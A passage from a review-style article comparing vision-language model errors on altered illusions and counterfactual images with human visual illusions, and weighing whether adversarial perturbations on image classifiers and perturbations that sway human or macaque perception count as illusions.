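The same failure occurs without images. An old trick question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks weighs more. They weigh the same. If the question is changed to two pounds of feathers and one pound of bricks, a model that answers from memory will still answer "the same". The change is in plain text, so the error can't come from an image encoder.

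Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such changes in *Recitation over Reasoning*, altering the conditions of elementary-school reasoning problems, often by changing a single phrase. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could lose about 60% of their performance. This shows that a language model can override clear evidence with a familiar answer even without an image. When the evidence is a picture, the language model may not always be at fault, because a weak signal from the encoder would also be easier to override.

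### Instructions and reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to rely on prior knowledge. Vo and colleagues found that this instruction raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points, and that asking the model to check its answer raised it by 2.7. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some pictures had been altered, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

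An instruction may change a model's default answer without making it compare more carefully. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge, its accuracy rose by 64 points on altered size illusions but fell by 84 on the originals, so the average of the two fell by about 10 points. GPT-5 had mostly switched from saying that the targets were equal to saying that they differed. A test with only altered pictures would have shown the large gain and missed the loss.

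Hints can mislead in a similar way. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one four-legged and one five-legged example, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. But three-quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could have scored about 75% by answering "five" for every mammal without counting. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time but was right only 8% of the time, because it miscounted in most of the other cases.

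Reasoning before answering helps a little. Alzahrani and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points in the four open models where they tested it. Vo and colleagues found that as the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined. They attribute the decline to overthinking, but models may also reason longest about the questions that are hardest for them.

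### Cropping, drawing and pointing

Tools let a model crop or enlarge part of a picture before it answers. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini with and without such tools, and average accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. One reason is that o4-mini used the tools for just 30% of the questions. Its accuracy averaged 51.6% when it did use them, but forcing it to use them every time wouldn't necessarily double its score, because it may have used them mainly when it had already detected something odd. Even when it used tools, it was correct on only 8% of the altered animals.

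Models that mark each object before counting are much more accurate at counting legs. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, returns a list of locations, and Vo and colleagues used the number of locations as its answer. That answer was correct for 74.4% of the altered animals, compared with 2.1% for the five large models. Molmo-72B, which marks objects in only some of its answers, reached 90.1% on animals when it did. Marking makes the usual answer less likely, because each leg needs its own location. It works less well for other subjects, and Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

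A vision-language model can fail to use the marks it draws on an image. Wang and Wang gave Gemini models tools to draw reference lines, crop regions and place crops side by side. To check whether a line was straight, the model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. It then often reported that the tested line was straight too, although that line visibly curved away from the reference.

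Their other example is less convincing. The model measured two greys that differed by one level out of 255 and called them effectively the same. Nobody could see that difference, and Wang and Wang note that image compression can produce shifts of this kind, so the model's answer was reasonable.

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful entry in the same competition. The entry used Claude Opus 4.6 and came second, with 90.48% accuracy on 630 pictures. It answered correctly on 98.57% of the original illusions and 82.38% of the altered ones, so it still did better when the usual answer was correct.

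Their program first identifies the type of illusion from words in the question. It then changes the picture to weaken the illusion or make the comparison easier. For the Ebbinghaus figure, it removes the surrounding discs, mirrors one half of the picture and lays it over the other, so that any difference in size appears as a ring. For two line segments that may or may not line up, it extends one of them across the gap. The prompt includes instructions for interpreting the altered picture. The model answers five times, and the majority answer is final.

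The system scored 56.7% on the full test with simple preprocessing and a simple prompt. Adding reference lines and highlighting the targets raised the score to 73.1%, and the final prompts and voting raised it to 90.5%. Zha and colleagues used two models during development and do not say which one produced the earlier scores, so part of the last gain may come from a better model.

They also compared their system with simpler methods on a small sample of the pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% on its own and 68.63% when told to reason step by step, while the full system scored 98.41%. The sample reportedly contained 63 pictures, but all the scores for the simpler methods correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 51. The methods may therefore not have been tested on the same pictures, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.

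The score of 90.48% shows that Claude Opus 4.6 can usually answer correctly once the illusion has been turned into an easier picture for it, but not that it resists its expectations on an unprepared picture. The program works only if the type of illusion is specified in advance, and some of its prompts favour a particular answer. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the prompt instructs the model to answer "equal" unless the difference is dramatic. This would help on original illusions but could make the model miss a real difference in an altered one.

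## How adversarial inputs and human illusions compare

Researchers often describe adversarial inputs as illusions for machines. If the comparison is right, the errors these inputs cause are a normal side effect of learning from experience, and people should have similar weaknesses. Otherwise, the errors come from something networks do differently from people.

### The argument for the analogy

Wiyatno and colleagues defend the comparison in their review. A visual system relies on rules that work on the scenes it usually meets. These rules can produce errors on unfamiliar inputs, and the errors help researchers work out the rules. Their examples include the Müller-Lyer illusion and a photograph of a dress whose colors people argued about online in 2015. Viewers corrected for the light they expected, so people used to bluish light tended to see the dress as white and gold, while people who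 assumed warm light saw it as blue and black.

Psychologists also use illusions to find where in the visual system an error arises. They can show a pattern to one eye and test for its after-effect in the other. If the effect carries over, it probably arises in the cortex, where signals from the two eyes combine. Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial perturbations similarly, training new networks on them to find out which patterns the first network had learned.

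A rule that causes errors can still be useful. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mach bands, in which the visual system exaggerates the contrast at the edge between a light area and a dark one. This helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues. Yang and colleagues attribute machine errors to brittle representations instead of useful shortcuts. The evidence doesn't support so sharp a contrast, because some perturbations exploit patterns that also help networks recognise real photographs, while others, such as Nakkiran's, do not.

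Unfamiliarity alone doesn't fully explain adversarial errors or human illusions. Random noise also makes a photograph unlike natural ones, but it usually doesn't change the network's label, and most odd arrangements of lines produce no illusion. To support the analogy, researchers need to identify the regularity that each input exploits.

### The argument against it

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that no known illusion is an adversarial input. An attacker can make a network give an arbitrary photograph an arbitrary wrong label with a tiny change. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01), they made an ordinary ResNet-50 label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Illusions, by contrast, depend on particular figures, such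 as the notched discs of the Kanizsa shapes. Wichmann and Geirhos also exclude pictures that are merely hard to recognise, and ambiguous ones such as the duck-rabbit drawing.

They accept that adversarial inputs might count as a new type of illusion if people were susceptible to them. But they conjecture that no change within the same size limit could make people see the bananas as a crocodile, because people rely on shape, which such a small change cannot alter much. To refute this "crocodile conjecture", an experimenter would have to show the altered picture at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and get people to choose "crocodile" over "banana".

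Some illusions are more general than this argument implies. A dark surround makes almost any grey patch look lighter, and adding fins to the ends of almost any line changes how long it looks. However, the surround and the fins are plainly visible, and each changes only apparent lightness or length by a limited amount, so an illustrator can't use them to make a viewer see whatever the illustrator chooses.

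Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that illusions take skill to create, whereas a single gradient step is often enough to fool a network. For example, the artist of the well-known drawing that shows either a young woman or an old one had to find lines that fit both. Borji also argues that human vision gave up a little accuracy on a tiny share of possible images in return for great robustness elsewhere. For instance, it compares brightness across a scene instead of measuring it exactly. Adversarial inputs, by contrast, lie close to ordinary photographs.

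Borji also argues that illusions affect many functions, including motion perception, attention and grouping, while most networks perform only one task. This difference may be temporary. Borji suggests that more complicated models could have more kinds of adversarial input. Vision-language models do make errors that depend on their knowledge of the subject when they are shown counterfactual images.

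### Searching for small changes that fool people

How easily researchers find an error depends on their search method as well as on how common the error is. They have no gradients to guide a search for errors in a human brain, and Wichmann and Geirhos note that human answers also vary from one trial to the next. If researchers could test networks only with random noise, they would probably conclude that networks had no weakness to small changes, because on large photographs the noise would have to be about 400 times as large as the smallest crafted change to cause an error.

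Black-box attacks need too many queries to be practical on people. Square Attack needs thousands per picture, whereas a session in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues had 130 trials. Researchers therefore search for image changes using a neural network as a model of the human visual system. If illusions seem rare only because this search is poor, a better model should find changes that work at sizes where earlier searches found none.

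Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in 21 neural sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*). Each day they showed the monkey altered pictures, refitted a robust network to the responses, and used it to design the next day's perturbations. For perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1, which is less than changing one pixel from black to white, the effect on the sites grew 2.7 times between the second day and the sixth. Random noise and blending in another photograph had much smaller effects.

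Every site was sensitive to perturbations, and one with a length of about 4 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to pictures from its most preferred one. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. When people saw an original and an altered picture one after the other, they detected a change of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

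Guo and colleagues asked how perception can seem so robust when the neurons behind it are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not. Suppose recognition depends on the average activity of 1,000 neurons. A perturbation that moves one neuron by 4 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged moves the average by only 0.004. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the monkey still recognised the objects, but the experiment did not test this because the monkey only had to look at the pictures.

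*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* tested how people classify faces altered using a network fitted to monkey neurons. People saw each picture for at least a second, then answered "human" or "monkey". With the largest perturbations tested, the best version of this method made them answer "monkey" to altered human faces 64% of the time. Perturbations built against 14 ordinary networks had little effect.

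Altering half of the answers still took a much larger change for people than for networks. The paper reports a difference of over a hundredfold, but it compares mean squared changes. In the table, these are converted to root-mean-square changes, in levels out of 255.

| Direction of the change | People | Networks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face towards monkey | 27 | 1.4 | 19 |
| Monkey face towards human | 23 | 2.1 | 11 |

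Even these ratios are probably too high, because attacks on networks were much easier to optimise. Using the neural model was not always the best way to design the images. Simply blending in a similar human face worked better for turning monkey faces into human ones.

The clearest behavioural evidence that the search for perturbations matters comes from Gaziv and colleagues. Their perturbations changed most of the answers people gave when generated using a robust network, but hardly any when generated using an ordinary one. The researchers treat these results as lower bounds because a more accurate model of human vision might reveal effective changes that theirs did not.

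None of this refutes the crocodile conjecture. On pictures of the size they used, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows an ℓ2 length of at most

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9,

so their ℓ2 budget of 30 was nearly eight times as long. The smallest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested do fit within the conjecture's budget, but the slight bias they produced is far from making anyone see a crocodile.

With a large perturbation budget, an attacker also has less need to search for an adversarial perturbation. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the perturbation's ℓ2 length can exceed 20, an attacker can change people's answers by pasting in a new object. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) uses a line drawing of a parachute laid over a photograph to show that even a small perturbation can be meaningful. It concludes that a vision system aligned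 with people should not be robust to every small change.

A perturbation budget of 30 is large enough to add a small drawing of a parachute to an image, and a person who then reports a parachute is correct. A perturbation of length 3.9 can shift only about 20 pixels by half their range.

Better searches have therefore found sensitivities that random noise had missed, but people still seem to need much larger changes than ordinary networks do.

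### Comparison by property

The table compares classic illusions, such as Müller-Lyer, with four kinds of input. The column for robust networks describes their effect on people.

| Property | Classic illusions | Small perturbations | Fooling images | Perturbations from robust networks | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity exploited | Often a cue to depth, light or motion, though many causes are disputed | Weak patterns that predict labels, plus quirks of one network | Patterns that favour one label over the others | Features that people also respond to | A familiar fact, such as a dog's four legs |
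| Size and look | Visible context | Hard to see, usually like noise | No original; static or bold patterns | Often visible parts of the target | A visible edit to one detail |
| Inputs that can be altered | Particular designs, some widely applicable | Almost any photograph, for an ordinary network | No starting photograph needed | Most kinds of picture tested | Subjects with a well-known property |
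| Type of error | Usually magnitude | Category | Category | Category, if it is an error | Usually a wrong number |
| Shared by observers | By most people, to varying degrees | Often by networks, very weakly by people | Some patterns partly shared with people | By robust networks and people | By many models, and by people at a glance |
| Effect of knowing the truth | Corrects the judgement, not the appearance | No clear equivalent in a classifier | No clear equivalent in a classifier | Untested in people | Warnings help models only a little |

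### Errors of magnitude and category

Most classic illusions change how long, bright or fast something looks, while most attacks change the label a network assigns to an input. Some illusions are exceptions. The Kanizsa square makes people see an edge that is not there, and seeing a face in an electrical socket involves what kind of thing the object appears to be.

The difference matters when researchers compare error rates. The two Müller-Lyer lines are the same length, so even a modest bias can determine which one a viewer picks as longer. If the fins make one line look 10% longer and the viewer's comparisons vary with a standard deviation of 3%, the viewer will pick that line more than 99.9% of the time. A clear photograph of a cat, by contrast, is usually far from the point where a person would call it a dog, so a modest bias doesn't change the answer.

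Even if nearly everyone gets an illusion wrong, people are therefore not necessarily as easy to fool as networks. A better measure than the error rate is the real difference in length that would cancel the illusion. This is closer to what researchers measure in networks, which is the smallest change that alters a label.

### Perceiving and judging

Someone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler learns that they are equal, but the lines still look unequal. Measuring corrects the viewer's judgment but not their perception, so their answer changes when they are asked how long the lines are but not when they are asked how the lines look.

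An ordinary image classifier has no such division between perception and belief. Nobody can tell it that a picture shows a panda, and it has no second output to record that the picture still "looks like" a gibbon. Adversarial training supplies the correct labels, but it works by changing the weights, which is closer to altering someone's vision through practice than to telling them a fact. So it makes little sense to ask whether a classifier would still make the error if it knew the correct label.

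Warning vision-language models in words about altered pictures improved their answers only slightly, or shifted their default answer without making them compare more carefully. This resembles the way an illusion persists after a person knows about it, but with models, words can also create the error. Yang and colleagues describe work by Tomer Ullman on figures that resemble illusions but have no illusory effect. When the question began "In this illusion", GPT-4o and Gemini Pro became much more likely to treat such a figure as a real illusion. How the Müller-Lyer lines look to a person does not depend in this way on what they are called.

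People and models may also go wrong at opposite stages of the process. After measuring, a person still sees the illusion but judges correctly. In the small model that Vo and colleagues probed, the early stage may have represented an animal's fifth leg correctly, and only the answer was wrong.

### Where each kind of input resembles an illusion

Small perturbations resemble illusions mainly because they can exploit regularities that help on ordinary inputs, and because observers with similar experience often make the same errors. They can change a model's description of an image as well as its label. Yang and colleagues reproduce an example in which a tiny change to a picture of two bears made InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, describe them as "two sheep in a field". The cause of such an error is much harder to see than the cause of an illusion, because a viewer who compares the original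 and altered pictures finds no obvious feature that explains it. In the Munker–White illusion, by contrast, stripes drawn across identical spheres make their colours look different, and the spheres look the same once the stripes are removed.

Fooling images with bold patterns resemble the faces people see in electrical sockets. A few features suggest an object that is not there, and people can sometimes guess which object the network reported. But people can notice the resemblance without believing that the object is there, and a classifier that outputs a single label has no way to indicate this difference. Fooling images that look like television static have less in common with illusions, since people shown newly generated static images matched them to the network's labels no better than chance.

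Among adversarial inputs, perturbations from robust networks have the effect on people that is closest to an illusion. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* suggests that altered pictures of this general kind could be a type of illusion, in which a slight change makes people assign an unambiguous picture to another category. To call the new answer an illusion, however, researchers would have to show that it is wrong. They can use a ruler to check a judgment about the lengths of two lines, but they have no instrument to check whether a dog altered to look like a bird is still a picture of a dog.

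Gaziv and colleagues also altered pictures towards two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and often produced images in which people could recognise features of both. This suggests that the perturbations add visible content. If people were told that a picture began as a dog, it might still look like a bird to them, but that would not show that they were seeing an illusion, because a drawing of a bird would also still look like a bird.

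Counterfactual images resemble illusions in a different way, because researchers can name the expectation and predict the error before the test. The expectation is narrower than many of those proposed to explain illusions. Converging lines can suggest depth in almost any scene, whereas the expectation of four legs applies to dogs and other familiar animals. The closest human equivalent may be missing a misprint in a familiar phrase. The altered animals misled people mainly at a glance, but the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after a longer look.
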